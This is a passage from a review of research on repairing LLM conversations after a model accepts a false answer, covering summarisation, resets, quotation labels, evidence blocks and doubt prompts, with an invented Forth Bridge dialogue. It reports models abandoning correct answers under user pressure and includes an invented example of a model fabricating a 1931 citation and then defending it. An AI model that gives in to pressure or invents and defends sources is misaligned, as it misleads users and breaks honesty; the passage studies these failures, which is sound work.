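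A summary can also reinforce an error. In turn 2 the model said "probably 1882" and warned that it might be wrong. A one-sentence summary could easily read "The model said that the bridge opened in 1882", which presents a guess as a fact. The summary of turn 7 could add that 1890 was the year of the widening. None of these studies measured how often that happens. A sensible precaution is to tell the summariser to keep doubts and sources, as in "The model guessed 1882 and was unsure; the user's guidebook gives 1890." This uses a few more tokens but preserves the disagreement and the evidence.

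*MT-OSC* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) condenses the user's messages as well as the replies, which removes more text but risks losing the user's instructions. Every few turns, a model called the Condenser runs in the background and writes a short pair of messages to replace the old ones. Its prompt contains worked examples of what to copy word for word, what to merge and what to drop. With an ordinary summary prompt, the summary often left out important user instructions, and scores fell. In the invented dialogue, a bad summary of turn 1 could lose the 120-word limit.

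A rule called the Decider sometimes keeps the raw history instead of condensing it. With the main settings, it does this if the replies in a four-turn window share more than 20% of their new words on average and the user has written more than 1,000 tokens. This protects details that the conversation keeps coming back to. On a task about describing tables, the score was 0.18 with the Decider and 0.09 without it. But the rule can't distinguish a repeated fact from a repeated error, so it can also protect an established false answer.

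Singh and colleagues tested the system on ten datasets. It cut the history by up to 72% in ten-turn chats, and its scores did not differ significantly from those with the full history ($p = 0.118$). This does not establish that the scores are the same, because with only ten datasets, three of which the system left uncondensed, the test could miss a real loss. Accuracy on maths problems rose from 83.5% to 84.8%, but accuracy on a task that requires recalling earlier instructions or text fell from 94.2% to 92.2%. With GPT-5 as the chat model, the average score rose by 3.3% in conversations of six or more turns.

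Singh and colleagues think that condensing helps because it drops assumptions the model made before it had all the information, but the timing limits this benefit. With a window of four turns, the model reads the condensed version of turns 1 to 4 only from turn 6, and turns 5 to 7 are still uncondensed at turn 8. The false draft and the invented widening would therefore both be in the model's context when it wrote the final text.

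### Omitting the model's replies

Software can remove the model's replies instead of summarising them, and keep only what the user wrote. Huang and colleagues replaced each reply with the words "[Response provided]" so that user and model messages still alternated. They told the model that the placeholders marked turns it had already answered and that it should concentrate on the latest message.

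Omitting the assistant's earlier replies did worse than summarising in the main experiment. It matched the full history for two of the four models on topic, and for only one on quality. The results changed when the earlier replies in the history were each model's own, as they are when a model repeats its own errors. Omitting the replies then worked better than keeping them for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, while Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 still gave better answers with the full history.

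A maths test gives more direct evidence about false answers, because each problem has one correct result. Huang and colleagues used 103 word problems that the user reveals piece by piece. Models did badly when they could see their earlier replies, and they recovered part of the loss when those replies were gone. In one problem, a man cuts planks from an 80-foot tree. Qwen3-4B assumed that the tree was a cylinder 10 inches across, though the user had said nothing about its width. It calculated a volume of 44.2 cubic feet, used 80% of that, and went on to 16.3 logs, 81.5 planks and earnings of $97.80. Without its earlier replies, it worked from the user's figures:

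$$80 \times 0.8 = 64 \text{ feet}, \quad 64 / 4 = 16 \text{ logs}, \quad 16 \times 5 = 80 \text{ planks}, \quad 80 \times \$1.20 = \$96$$

The correct answer is $96. Every step of the first calculation followed from the one before, so rechecking only the last step would not have found the mistake.

Huang and colleagues use the term "context pollution" for errors, false claims and habits of style that carry over from a model's earlier replies into later ones. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 look for it in 729 replies by GPT-5.2 from 150 WildChat conversations. It flagged 104 replies, about 14%, across 59 conversations. GPT-5.2 followed an earlier plan instead of the user's new instruction in 39 cases, reused faulty code in 30, and repeated an earlier false claim in 27.

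So repeated false claims appeared in under 4% of the replies. Even if a cut removed them all, it would barely change a comparison of general quality across all replies, which is another reason not to treat those comparisons as tests of reversal.

Huang and colleagues tested whether the length of the history caused the flagged replies in the three largest categories. They replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, mostly Wikipedia passages, with random Python code for the coding errors. GPT-5.2 then answered again, and Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged none of the new replies. Length alone evidently did not produce these errors, which agrees with the flat hallucination rates that Jara--Mikolajczak and colleagues found in long trivia conversations.

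But the result of zero is limited evidence, because the new history contained no false claim for the model to repeat and the original kind of carryover could hardly occur. The test also didn't measure whether the new answers were correct. The researchers report no second attempt with the original history, and a retry alone might have removed some of the errors. In one of the new replies, GPT-5.2 apologised for its "earlier replies" and called them unrelated garbage text. It treated text it had not written as its own because of the text's position in the transcript.

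Removing every reply is wasteful when the user wants to build on one of them. Huang and colleagues therefore trained a filter that decides at each turn whether GPT-5.2 should see its earlier replies. The filter estimates the probability that GPT-5 would prefer the answer written with them, and subtracts a penalty for length:

$$\text{score}_i = P(\text{full history preferred}) - \lambda\,\frac{l_i}{\bar{l}}$$

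Here $l_i$ is the number of tokens in the model's earlier replies at turn $i$, $\bar{l}$ is the average over all turns, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for length. The model sees its earlier replies only if the score reaches a chosen threshold. This kept over 99% of the full history's performance with 87% as many tokens. The saving is modest, and the filter predicted GPT-5's verdict poorly, with an F1 score of 0.61 out of 1. It was also trained on general preferences, not specifically to drop false replies.

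In the invented dialogue, omission causes two further problems. The user's last request refers to the second title, but no titles remain in the context, so the model may ask for the title or invent one. The false date also remains in turn 6, in the user's own words, next to the guidebook's date in turn 7. The user can solve both problems by pasting the title into the last message and removing "1882" from turn 6.

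### Keeping only the last exchange, or nothing

Models can often respond well with little of the conversation history. When Huang and colleagues kept only the latest message and the exchange before it, all four models stayed on topic as well as they did with the full history, and the quality of three models' responses was just as good. This is partly because people often change the subject or ask complete questions. GPT-5 classified 36.4% of the user messages after the first as self-contained, such as a request to describe an unmade Christopher Nolan film. Other messages gave enough detail for the model to start over.

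For a false answer, though, the last exchange is often the worst one to keep. Users tend to challenge an error just before they look for a repair, so the most recent reply may well be the model's defence of it, as in turn 7. The cut also removes the designers' names and all the limits from turn 1, which would not matter if the next question were unrelated.

Deleting the whole history clearly harmed quality for all four models. About a third of messages may be self-contained, but the others depend on something earlier, and a model with no history has to guess what "the second title" means. Deletion therefore harms the model's work on the task more than its answer about the disputed fact, since a question like "When did the Forth Bridge open?" is complete without the history.

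This suggests using the fresh-context probe to settle the date, then returning to a repaired version of the original conversation for the final text. General quality scores can't show whether a fresh chat brings back the right answer, so that needs a matched test.

### Rebuilding the user's request

A user who starts again can also keep the whole task by putting everything needed into one new prompt. For the display text, that would be the audience, the word limit, the two designers, the chosen title and the 1890 date, in perhaps 100 tokens. The prompt wouldn't mention 1882 or the widening.

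Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) make most of the case for complete prompts in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They took tasks that normally come as one instruction, split each into pieces, and had a simulated user reveal the pieces over several turns. All the models they tested did worse this way. The paper's earlier version (2025) lists four causes: models try to answer before they have enough information, rely too much on their own wrong attempts, pay too little attention to the middle turns, and write long answers full of assumptions. Because models neglect the middle turns, a correction in turn 4 can have little effect on turn 8 even when the full history is kept.

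The same version separates a model's best performance from its reliability. Scores near the top of the range fell by 16% on average, but the best and worst runs of the same instruction differed by about 50 percentage points. The result of a single retry is therefore weak evidence about whether a repair works.

Laban and colleagues tried two remedies that repeat the user's information without removing the model's attempts. Snowball repeats all the earlier information at every turn, and recap repeats it once at the end. *ERGO* (Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues, 2025) compares both with a method that starts a new chat. The table gives average scores over five kinds of task, including code, database queries and maths.

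| Method | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete task in one message | 73.8 | 79.2 |
| Task in pieces, with the full history | 44.3 | 51.4 |
| Snowball | 54.0 | 57.4 |
| Recap | 57.7 | 66.3 |
| ERGO | 71.8 | 75.6 |

Recap recovered about half of the loss. The wrong attempts were still in the history, which may explain why the other half remained, though the comparison doesn't isolate that cause. Recap is also hard to automate because software can't predict which message will be the last, although a user who is about to ask for the final text knows.

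ERGO decides when to start again by measuring the model's uncertainty. If $P_i(v)$ is the probability that the model assigns to token $v$ at position $i$ in a reply of $n$ tokens, the average entropy of the reply is

$$\bar{H} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_v P_i(v)\log P_i(v)$$

$\bar{H}$ is low when the model puts most of its probability on one continuation at each step, and high when it spreads its probability over many. If $\bar{H}$ rises by more than a set threshold from one turn to the next, ERGO has the model rewrite all the user's messages as one prompt. A new instance of the model answers that prompt without the old conversation in its context, and the dialogue continues from there.

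The timing of the resets seems to matter. On Llama-3.1-8B, Khalid and colleagues compared ERGO with resets at random times and at fixed intervals, using 50 questions per task. On a task about calling software functions, ERGO used the fewest resets and gained the most, 12.5 percentage points compared with 4.5 for random resets and 8.5 for fixed ones.

The resets cannot explain all of the improvement in the table. GPT-4o triggered one reset for every 51 pieces of information, and a question had about six pieces, so roughly one question in eight or nine involved a reset. Even if every reset had raised a score from zero to full marks, the average would have risen by only about 12 points, but it rose by 24. Khalid and colleagues reused the earlier study's scores for the unrepaired conversations, so other differences between the two sets of runs may account for the rest.

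The scoring is also lenient. On four of the five tasks, a run ends with full marks as soon as any reply is correct, so the model gets several chances when the prompt is split across turns but only one when the prompt is complete. Because the run ends there, the scores can't show whether the model would have kept the correct answer on the next turn, which a successful reversal requires.

Khalid and colleagues warn that repeated rewriting can drop details, and that ERGO leaves out the model's replies even when they contain something the user needs. In the invented dialogue, the rewritten prompt would lack the titles but contain both 1882 and 1890, because the user mentioned both. The model doing the rewriting might choose the wrong one.

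ERGO may not trigger a reset once a false answer is established. It resets when uncertainty rises suddenly, which could happen in turn 2, while the model's answer is still uncertain. By turn 7 the model may be repeating 1882 with high probability at every token, as in the high-certainty errors that Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues found. In that case the user's objection is a better signal for starting again than the model's entropy.

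## Whether a reset brings back the correct answer

A researcher can test whether a reset works by running the fresh-context probe on a model that has just accepted something false. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) did this in *Knowledge After Collapse* with eight small models they ran themselves and six larger ones they accessed through online services.

### Saving the conversation at the false answer

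The experiment started with 1,500 short factual questions. A question was eligible for a model only if the model answered two wordings of it correctly before anyone argued with it, so a later wrong answer couldn't simply mean that the model lacked the fact. Few questions qualified. Llama 3.2 3B had the most among the small models, 313, and the weakest model had 22.

A simulated user then argued for one false answer for up to four turns. The first message contradicted the model and supplied the false answer, the second claimed certainty, the third insisted that the model was still wrong, and the fourth cited a trusted reference. As soon as the model gave the false answer as its own, which the researchers call collapse, they stopped and saved the transcript. A hedge or a different wrong answer did not count as collapse. Llama 3.2 3B collapsed on 300 of its 313 questions, and Qwen 3.5 9B on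 159 of its 287.

Each test question then went into its own copy of the saved transcript. The grader sorted the replies into correct answers, repeats of the user's false answer, abstentions, and a few other errors. In one run, five models gave 126 replies with the full conversation in place. Of these, 68 were correct, 20 repeated the false answer, 36 abstained or hedged, and 2 gave some other answer. Right-or-wrong scoring would count 58 failures, but only about a third of them repeated the false answer.

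In one conversation, Llama 3.2 3B correctly placed the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in Sarajevo, then accepted Belgrade under pressure. When the researchers asked the question again in the same conversation, the model mentioned Sarajevo but did not commit to it, which counts as an abstention. In an empty chat, it confidently answered Sarajevo.

### Four histories and one question

In the first results, Llama 3.2 3B gave the right answer in 24 of its 300 collapsed conversations and in 267 of 300 empty chats. This difference may not be due to the reset alone, because the wording of the final prompts and the random seeds also differed. Dutta and colleagues therefore ran a corrected experiment on 46 collapsed conversations from the same model, in which they held the wording and seeds fixed and changed only the history.

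| What the model reads before the final question | Correct | User's false answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full conversation | 16 | 17 | 13 |
| Only the first question and the model's correct answer | 32 | 1 | 13 |
| Only the first question and the reply "I have noted the question." | 42 | 0 | 4 |
| Nothing | 41 | 0 | 5 |

In all four versions, the final message repeated the question and told the model to answer from its own knowledge, "disregarding any prior claims". The top row shows the results of this message when the false history was still there. All 46 conversations had just ended in the false answer. After the final message, the model dropped that answer in 29 of them but gave the correct one in only 16. Some of this change may have come from repeating the question rather than from the instruction, and the results can't separate the two because every version included both.

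Removing the pressure and the false replies had a much larger effect. The difference between the full conversation and the neutral exchange is 26 cases out of 46, which remains highly significant after correcting for the number of comparisons ($p \approx 2 \times 10^{-7}$).

In the second row, the model did worse than with no history at all, even though the history contained nothing false and included the right answer. The instruction to disregard prior claims might be responsible, since the only one left was the model's own correct answer. The difference was not significant after the correction ($p = 0.112$), so it could also be chance. If it is real, someone who has already cleaned up a history is better off not adding an instruction to ignore it.

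### When the false answer goes but the right one stays away

Resets removed the false answer more reliably than they restored the correct one. The corrected experiments include 341 replies from empty chats, excluding eight cases that the researchers chose because a reset had failed on them before. None of these replies gave the user's false answer, and 292 (86%) gave the correct one. The other 49 were abstentions or different errors.

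Most of those 49 came from one set of conversations, in which Llama 3.2 3B had collapsed after a single message in one of 12 wordings. In empty chats, it answered 38 of 70 correctly. The 70 cases come from at most 37 questions, so a few difficult questions could have produced many of the failures. The model had answered each question correctly twice before the pressure began, as the eligibility check required.

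Strict grading explains some of the failures in empty chats. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answered all 62 questions correctly with the conversation in place but failed on 8 of them in empty chats. In three of those eight, it gave the accepted answer in a full sentence, but the grader counted only the short answer as correct.

### Models that did not need the reset

The corrected experiment shows a clear benefit from a reset only for Llama 3.2 3B. Qwen 3.5 4B was right in 27 of 31 cases with the full conversation and 29 with no conversation, while DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B was right in 30 and 32 of 34. Neither model's improvement from the full conversation to the neutral exchange was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Both models usually recovered when told to disregard prior claims, which left few errors for a reset to correct.

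The six larger models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, accepted the false answer in only 87 of 862 eligible cases. Afterwards, they answered 79 of the 87 correctly with the conversation in place and 75 in empty chats. Qwen 3.8 27B was right in all 27 of its cases with the conversation and in 24 without it. The two conditions used differently worded prompts, as in the first Llama experiment, so the slightly lower score in empty chats may not be an effect of the reset. But these cases don't support resetting as a general policy. In most of them, deleting the conversation would have lost the user's other instructions without improving accuracy.

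Counting all 79 correct answers as reversals also overstates the total. In another version, the researchers kept the conversation, added five unrelated exchanges, and asked the question in new words. The larger models answered 57 of the 87 questions correctly, so at least 22 of the 79 recoveries did not hold when the question was reworded and were not reversals. The new wordings may have been slightly harder. In a separate check without pressure, three small models answered 108 of 115 questions correctly in the original wording and 101 in the new one. That gap is much smaller than the fall from 79 to 57, though the models and questions were different.

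The exact figures also changed between runs. With the full conversation, Llama 3.2 3B answered 7 of the 46 questions correctly in an earlier run and 16 in the corrected run. In empty chats, it answered 42 and 41 correctly. Both runs therefore favour the reset, but its advantage fell from 35 questions to 25. The researchers used temperature zero, which makes the model choose its most probable token each time. When they repeated requests within the corrected run, all 276 sets of three replies matched exactly. Exact repetition on one setup therefore doesn't guarantee the same result on another.

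All these errors began with a user who argued for a falsehood, and the eligibility check admitted only facts that the model could already supply. A reset has the best chance of working under these conditions. If a model guessed a wrong date without a user arguing for it, the model may be unable to supply the right one even after a reset.

### Asking the model to start over

When a user types "ignore what I said and start again", the whole conversation stays in the context. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) compared such requests with repairs that change the history. The study tested seven open-weight models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on 500 multiple-choice questions each from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and MMLU-Pro, which has harder questions from many subjects. A simulated user pushed a randomly chosen wrong option over three turns, whether or not the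 model could already answer the question.

The main measure compares the probability of the wrong option $w$ after a repair $\rho$ with its probability in a clean chat:

$$\Delta^\rho = p^\rho(w) - p^{\text{clean}}(w)$$

For example, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the wrong option an average probability of 0.166 on TruthfulQA in a clean chat and 0.897 under pressure. After the user asked it to reset the conversation and ignore the earlier preference, the probability fell to 0.665. This was still 0.499 higher than in the clean chat, so most of the effect of the pressure remained.

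Shnaidman counted a model as recovered on a question collection if this gap was within 0.025 of zero and accuracy was no more than one percentage point below the clean level. The model also had to meet three limits on how it spread its probability over the options. Seven models and two collections make 14 model-collection pairs.

| Repair | The pressure turns | Pairs recovered, of 14 |
|---|---|---|
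| The user asks for a reset | Stay | 2 |
| The user admits that the claim was wrong | Stay | 2 |
| The system message warns against unsupported claims | Stay | 2 |
| The user asks the model to check the facts silently first | Stay | 3 |
| A neutral summary | Replaced | 11 |
| A rebuilt question with the user's claims left out | Replaced | 12 |
| Truncation to the last message | Removed | 14 |
| Deletion | Removed | 14 |

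An admission of error does surprisingly poorly, given that the user openly withdraws the claim. However, the published thresholds are strict, and a gap too far from zero in either direction counts as a failure. On TruthfulQA, Llama-3.1-8B failed with a gap of −0.058, meaning it was less likely to choose the wrong option after the request for a reset than in a clean chat.

Deletion was certain to score perfectly because it leaves a prompt identical to the clean one, and the scoring reads probabilities directly from the model without random sampling. Truncation's score was not guaranteed in this way because its prompt ended with a different message. The summary and the rebuilt question score almost as well as deletion. The summary mentions only that there was a factual question, that the conversation covered some options, and that no user claim counts as verified, so it is an easier case than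 a summary that has to preserve the details of a task.

Recovery only returns a model to its original answer, which may be wrong. On MMLU-Pro, accuracy after context deletion was between 27% and 46%.

Shnaidman also removed the pressure one turn at a time, using five pairs where asking for a reset had left a large gap. The average gap was 0.462 with all three turns in place and 0.408 without the strongest. With only the mildest turn left, which merely suggested that the wrong option might be right, the gap was still 0.278, or 60% of its original size. It fell to 0.001 only when all three turns were gone. Deleting only the most heated part of an argument about 1882 would probably also leave much of the problem in place.

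### Keeping the claim as a quotation

When the user needs a record of what someone claimed, the software can leave the claim in the history but mark it as an unverified quotation. Dutta and colleagues tried this on 167 saved conversations, 93 from Llama 3.2 3B and 74 from Qwen 3.5 4B. The models repeated the false answer in 70 cases when the history contained the claim as an assertion, followed by the model's acceptance, and in 13 when the claim was marked as an unverified quotation.

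Nearly all the improvement came from Llama, whose rate of false answers fell by 58 percentage points, compared with 4 for Qwen. The new label removed the speaker's endorsement and added a warning, so the experiment can't show which change helped. The figures count only false answers, so an abstention counts the same as a correct reply.

Shnaidman found a similar pattern across all 14 pairs when varying the earlier messages but keeping the same reset request. The remaining gap was 0.303 after user pressure, 0.165 after a neutral remark that some people mention the wrong answer, and 0.072 after a statement that the answer was unsupported or incorrect. It was 0.046 after a quotation from "a previous user" with a note not to treat it as evidence. The pressure lasted three turns and the other messages only one, so repetition probably explains part of the difference. Even so, a message rejecting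 the false answer made the model somewhat more likely to choose it. When there is no need to record the dispute, it seems safer to write "The bridge opened in 1890" than "The bridge did not open in 1882".

The effect of the model's own false reply is less clear. When Dutta and colleagues replaced the user's last push with neutral text but left the model's false answer in place, five models answered 78 of 126 questions correctly. When they deleted both the push and the false answer, the number rose to 96. This suggests that the model's reply does some of the harm. But in the quotation experiment, relabelling only the model's reply had an average effect of at most 10 percentage points in either direction. Shnaidman could not separate the two influences because every history contained both. This gap in the evidence is important because, when no user suggested the hallucination, only the model's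 own words can be removed.

### Losing the valid corrections

Dutta and colleagues tested software that ran resets automatically, but only when a model changed its answer. The software asked the original question in one fresh chat and a rephrased version in another. If the two replies agreed, it gave the user that answer, and otherwise it abstained. The table gives the combined results for Qwen 3.5 4B and Llama 3.2 3B.

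| Outcome | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| The false answer persists | 2 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Correct answers on the clean panel | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Correct answers after a valid correction | 163 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Correct answers after a false correction | 0 of 200 | 5 of 200 |

The policy prevented two persistent false answers but lost all 163 correct answers that had followed valid corrections. The fresh chats contained neither the user's correction nor any evidence for it, so the models could rely only on their training. The policy also treated every change of answer as suspicious, even though a valid correction should change the answer. The harm depends on how often users are right, which a later section covers.

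Another option is to keep the conversation and add evidence. Shnaidman put a block of trusted evidence in the final message and told the model to use it and not to rely on the user's earlier claims. Average accuracy across the 14 pairs rose from 36.8% with a plain request for a reset to 92.9% with the evidence, and the share of replies that chose the user's wrong option fell from 41.2% to 4.3%. These results are an upper limit because the evidence came from the benchmark's own reference or correct answers, and a real search might find less direct evidence or none.

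Dutta and colleagues tested models on 115 conversations in which a model had already accepted a false answer. When the user supplied the right answer without evidence, the models got 108 right. When the user made another false claim and the prompt included a verified passage that contradicted it, they got only 24 right. The models mostly went along with the user's latest claim, whether it was true or false.

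The two studies' results probably differ because of the final message. In the first study, that message labelled the evidence as trusted and did not restate the wrong answer as a claim, whereas the second study presented the false claim with the evidence. A user who wants to keep the Forth Bridge conversation should therefore quote the guidebook in the last message, ask for an answer based on it, and leave out 1882.

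### Tokens that make a model ignore its context

In principle, a model could be made to ignore earlier text without anyone deleting it. In *How to Make LLMs Forget*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tried this with specially trained tokens. They worked with in-context knowledge edits, which put a false statement such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" before a question, along with examples that teach the model to answer accordingly. After such an edit, Llama 3.1 8B gave its original answer in 0.6% of cases.

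The researchers then inserted a new token between the false material and the question. They left the model unchanged and adjusted only the numbers that represent the token, to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{KL}[P_r \,\|\, P_o] + \mathrm{KL}[P_n \,\|\, P_o]$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. $P_o$ is the model's next-token distribution given the question alone. $P_r$ is its distribution given the false material, the new token and the question, and $P_n$ is its distribution given only the new token and the question. The first term therefore rewards a return to the original answer, and the second penalizes changes to the answer when there is no false material.

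Adding a single token restored the original answer in about 82% of cases for Llama 3.1 8B and 79% for the older GPT-J. In GPT-J, the original first token was still among the ten most probable in over 60% of cases after the edit, before the researchers added a token. This supports the idea behind a reset, which is that the false statement outranks the model's earlier answer without erasing it. The test compared only the next token with the model's original output, which could itself be wrong.

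The trained token doesn't correspond to any word, so nobody can type it into a chat, and training it requires access to the model's internals. Youssef and colleagues looked for substitutes in the ordinary vocabulary. The best set restored 73% of GPT-J's answers, but on Llama 3.1 8B none restored even 1%. They only tried strings of one to ten tokens, chosen for their similarity to the trained ones, so the results don't show that a clearly worded sentence would fail.

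The trained tokens also changed 9% to 15% of the model's answers to ordinary questions, which came with no false material and no useful context to lose. A token that makes a model ignore everything before it would probably discard the guidebook's date as readily as 1882. The researchers suggest using the tokens only when a detector finds signs of an edit, but their detector looks for any edit, whether or not the new information is true.

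### Errors that return from other inputs

Even a complete reset fails if the false statement also appears in other material the model reads. Liu (2026), in *When Generated Information Returns*, studied this in a simulation where models write short articles from accounts they receive, and later writers receive some of those articles. The context combines earlier model output with outside material, as in a chat with attached documents, though the simulation involves no conversation.

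In one experiment, Liu edited earlier articles that reported a false detail without endorsing or rejecting it, replacing the detail with a vague phrase of the same length. One article concerned a NASA briefing in Washington that some accounts placed in Houston. The edit changed "place the event in Houston" to "place it in one location". A model that read the edited article still wrote that most community posts put the event in Houston, because "Houston" also appeared in the outside accounts.

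Across 12 facts, two models repeated the complete false claim without rejecting it in 36 of 48 new articles after reading the original history, and in 36 of 48 after reading the edited one. In an earlier sample, the counts were 35 and 36. These totals understate the effect of editing because they include cases where the researcher found nothing suitable to change. Across the full set of 15 facts, only 28 of the 60 history articles were changed. For one misquoted statement, one model repeated the false claim in both of its articles when the history contained the false detail, and in neither when the detail was removed. A second sample gave the same result.

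The Forth Bridge user would have the same problem after opening an empty chat and attaching the old draft, which still contains 1882. Before a reset, it makes sense to search everything that will go into the new chat, including the user's own notes, for the false date.

Liu also found a drawback to keeping a falsehood as a reported claim. When later writers read generated articles instead of outside replacements, the number of final articles that endorsed the false claim fell from 22 of 96 to 14, but the number that contained the complete claim rose from 85 to 92. The models asserted the claim less often but kept reporting that others asserted it. Likewise, labeling 1882 as a quotation might stop the model from giving that date as its own answer, but the children's display text could still say that some people think the bridge opened in 1882.

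## Instructing the model to suppose it is wrong

A user who needs the whole conversation can leave the history alone and change the request. People use several requests for this, and only one of them calls for a new answer. The others call for different kinds of text, though people tend to describe them all as "asking the model to reconsider".

### Four instructions and one false citation

Suppose the Forth Bridge user asks for a source for 1882. The model cites a nonexistent 1931 article, "The Opening of the Forth Bridge" by R. Calder Munro. The user searches two library catalogues and finds nothing, and the model replies that the catalogues must be incomplete. The table gives four instructions the user could try next, with invented replies.

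| Instruction | Sample wording | What it asks for | A possible reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | "Could you be wrong about that article?" | Reasons why the answer might be wrong | Yes, the author's name or the year may be inaccurate |
| Supposition | "Assume that the article does not exist. What would explain my failed searches?" | An explanation that holds under the assumption | The catalogues would then be right, and 1882 would have no source |
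| Disregard | "Answer as if you had not cited any article. What evidence is there for the opening year?" | A new answer | A different source, or the same article again |
| Argument for a preset opposing answer | "Argue that the article does not exist. Do not defend the citation." | A one-sided case | No other work seems to cite it, and the title is suspiciously generic |

A model could give any of these replies and still list the article in its next message. Telling it to doubt produces reasons, telling it to suppose produces an if-then statement, and telling it to argue a preset position produces advocacy, so the user still has to ask for the answer. With the disregard instruction, the user asks for the answer directly, but the article remains in the history, where the model can still read it.

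A criticism of the earlier answer is also weaker evidence than it looks. If $c$ is the criticism, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong} \mid c)}{P(\text{right} \mid c)} = \frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})} \times \frac{P(c \mid \text{wrong})}{P(c \mid \text{right})}$$

If a model would criticise a right answer as readily as a wrong one, the last fraction is 1 and the criticism should not change the user's mind. The preset argument comes close to this, because the model writes the case against the article whether or not the article exists. The argument can still be useful if it includes something the user can look up.

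Only the disregard instruction has been tested directly on false answers that a model had just accepted. In the experiment by Dutta and colleagues, two models usually recovered after this instruction, but Llama 3.2 3B usually did not. Chen and colleagues found that a similar prompt to rely on internal knowledge hardly changed the scores they measured. None of the studies of doubt, supposition and preset argument below starts from a false answer that the model has repeated and defended, so they do not show how often a model would reverse such an answer, and their results apply to it only by analogy.

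### Asking whether the answer could be wrong

In *Could you be wrong*, Hills (2025) borrowed the doubt instruction from research on human judgement and demonstrated it on three questions with ChatGPT-4o. In one, the model had to assign each word in a list to Sara or John, and it gave all the home and family words to Sara and all the work words to John. Another was a multiple-choice question about a disorder of the "Glianorex", an organ that researchers had invented for a test. The model chose one of the patients described, although the options included "I don't know or cannot answer". The third was about the "too much choice" effect, the idea that people choose less readily from larger selections. The model described the effect without mentioning that a review of 50 experiments had found its average size to be virtually zero.

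After each answer, Hills typed "Could you be wrong?" The model then said that its word list had followed gender stereotypes, that the disorder appeared to be fictional, and that some replications of the choice effect had failed. Hills ran each case more than ten times with consistent results, and got comparable results from Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. If the model only concedes that it could be wrong, Hills recommends replying "OK, explain all the ways you could be wrong."

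These are demonstrations on selected questions whose first answers had known faults. Hills did not ask the same question of a model that had answered correctly, so $P(c \mid \text{right})$ is unknown, and did not count how often an answer changed permanently. None of the published replies fully reverses the first answer, either. The model offered to revise the word list if the user had another basis in mind, and it concluded that the choice effect was real under certain conditions. The Glianorex reply comes closest, since a fictional disorder undermines every choice of patient, but the model is not asked the question again in the published exchange.

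One of the human experiments that Hills cites did include that extra step. Participants considered how their first estimate might be wrong, then made a second, and combining the two improved accuracy. This works for quantities that people misjudge in both directions. It would not work for the bridge, because averaging 1882 and 1890 gives 1886, which is the wrong year.

### Comparing confidence in altered statements

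Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Probing for Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, uses false alternatives to look for weak spots in an answer. The program splits the answer into separate statements and has the model write altered versions of each, four per statement in the main setup. There are four kinds of alteration:

- A factual probe changes a person, thing or relationship, such as Newton for Einstein as the author of relativity.
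- A temporal probe changes a date or a sequence, such as 1944 for the end of the Second World War.
- A quantitative probe changes a number, such as three chambers for the human heart.
- A logical probe breaks or reverses a causal claim, such as wet streets causing rain.

The program then obtains the model's confidence in the original statement $s$ and in each altered version $c$ from the set $C(s)$, and averages the differences:

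$$\text{Sensitivity}(s) = \frac{1}{|C(s)|}\sum_{c \in C(s)} |\text{Conf}(s) - \text{Conf}(c)|$$

Suppose the model has 90% confidence in 1882 and between 80% and 85% in four neighbouring years. The sensitivity is then below 0.1, which suggests the model has no firm date. The program combines the sensitivity with the variance of the confidence scores to estimate the chance of a hallucination, and flags the statement if the estimate exceeds a threshold.

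This test can miss an established false answer. If the model has defended 1882 for several turns, it may assign 90% confidence to that year and 10% to any other year, including 1890. The sensitivity is then 0.8, which the method treats as a sign of solid knowledge. Running the probe in an empty chat would help only if the error came from the conversation.

The last step revises the flagged statements, mostly by hedging them. The program adds words like "reportedly", puts "around" before a date, turns a number into a range, or weakens a causal claim to a correlation. "The bridge opened around 1882" is vaguer than the original statement but still misleading. It would count at best as an abstention under the definitions used for the other repairs.

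Feng tested the method on 100 question-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, 200 factual statements and 50 known hallucinations. On TruthfulQA, it had an F1 score, which balances missed hallucinations against false alarms, of 0.816. The best alternative, which checks whether repeated answers agree, scored 0.786. A difference of this size on 100 pairs can come down to a few answers, and Feng chose the thresholds to maximise F1 on TruthfulQA. The reported accuracy of 85% is also puzzling, because Feng describes the 100 pairs as balanced between truthful and misleading answers, and on such a set the reported precision and recall imply an accuracy of about 82%.

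The reported 24.5% reduction in "hallucination scores" after revision is a drop of 0.245 points, from an average of 0.734 to 0.489, or about a third of the original value. It does not measure the share of false answers corrected. Feng's examples add to the uncertainty. One revision changes the date of the fall of the Berlin Wall from 1988 to "around late 1989", which hedging alone cannot do. Another takes the length of the Nile from "external validation", although the method is supposed to need no outside source. Feng attributes the Nile flag to minimal sensitivity in the text but lists a sensitivity of 0.72 in the accompanying table. Until someone repeats the evaluation on a larger set and counts corrected answers, the method is better used to choose which claims to check than to correct them.

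### Arguing for an answer chosen in advance

Most of the work on preset arguments used models that are now obsolete. In *Counterfactual Debating with Preset Stances for Hallucination Elimination of LLMs*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-3.5 usually kept a wrong answer when asked to reflect. More than half of the errors that remained after reflection were the original wrong answer. They therefore assigned each candidate answer to a separate copy of the model and asked each copy why its answer was correct. A critic model then tried to persuade each copy that its answer was wrong, and the copy defended it. Another instance read the debates and chose the final answer.

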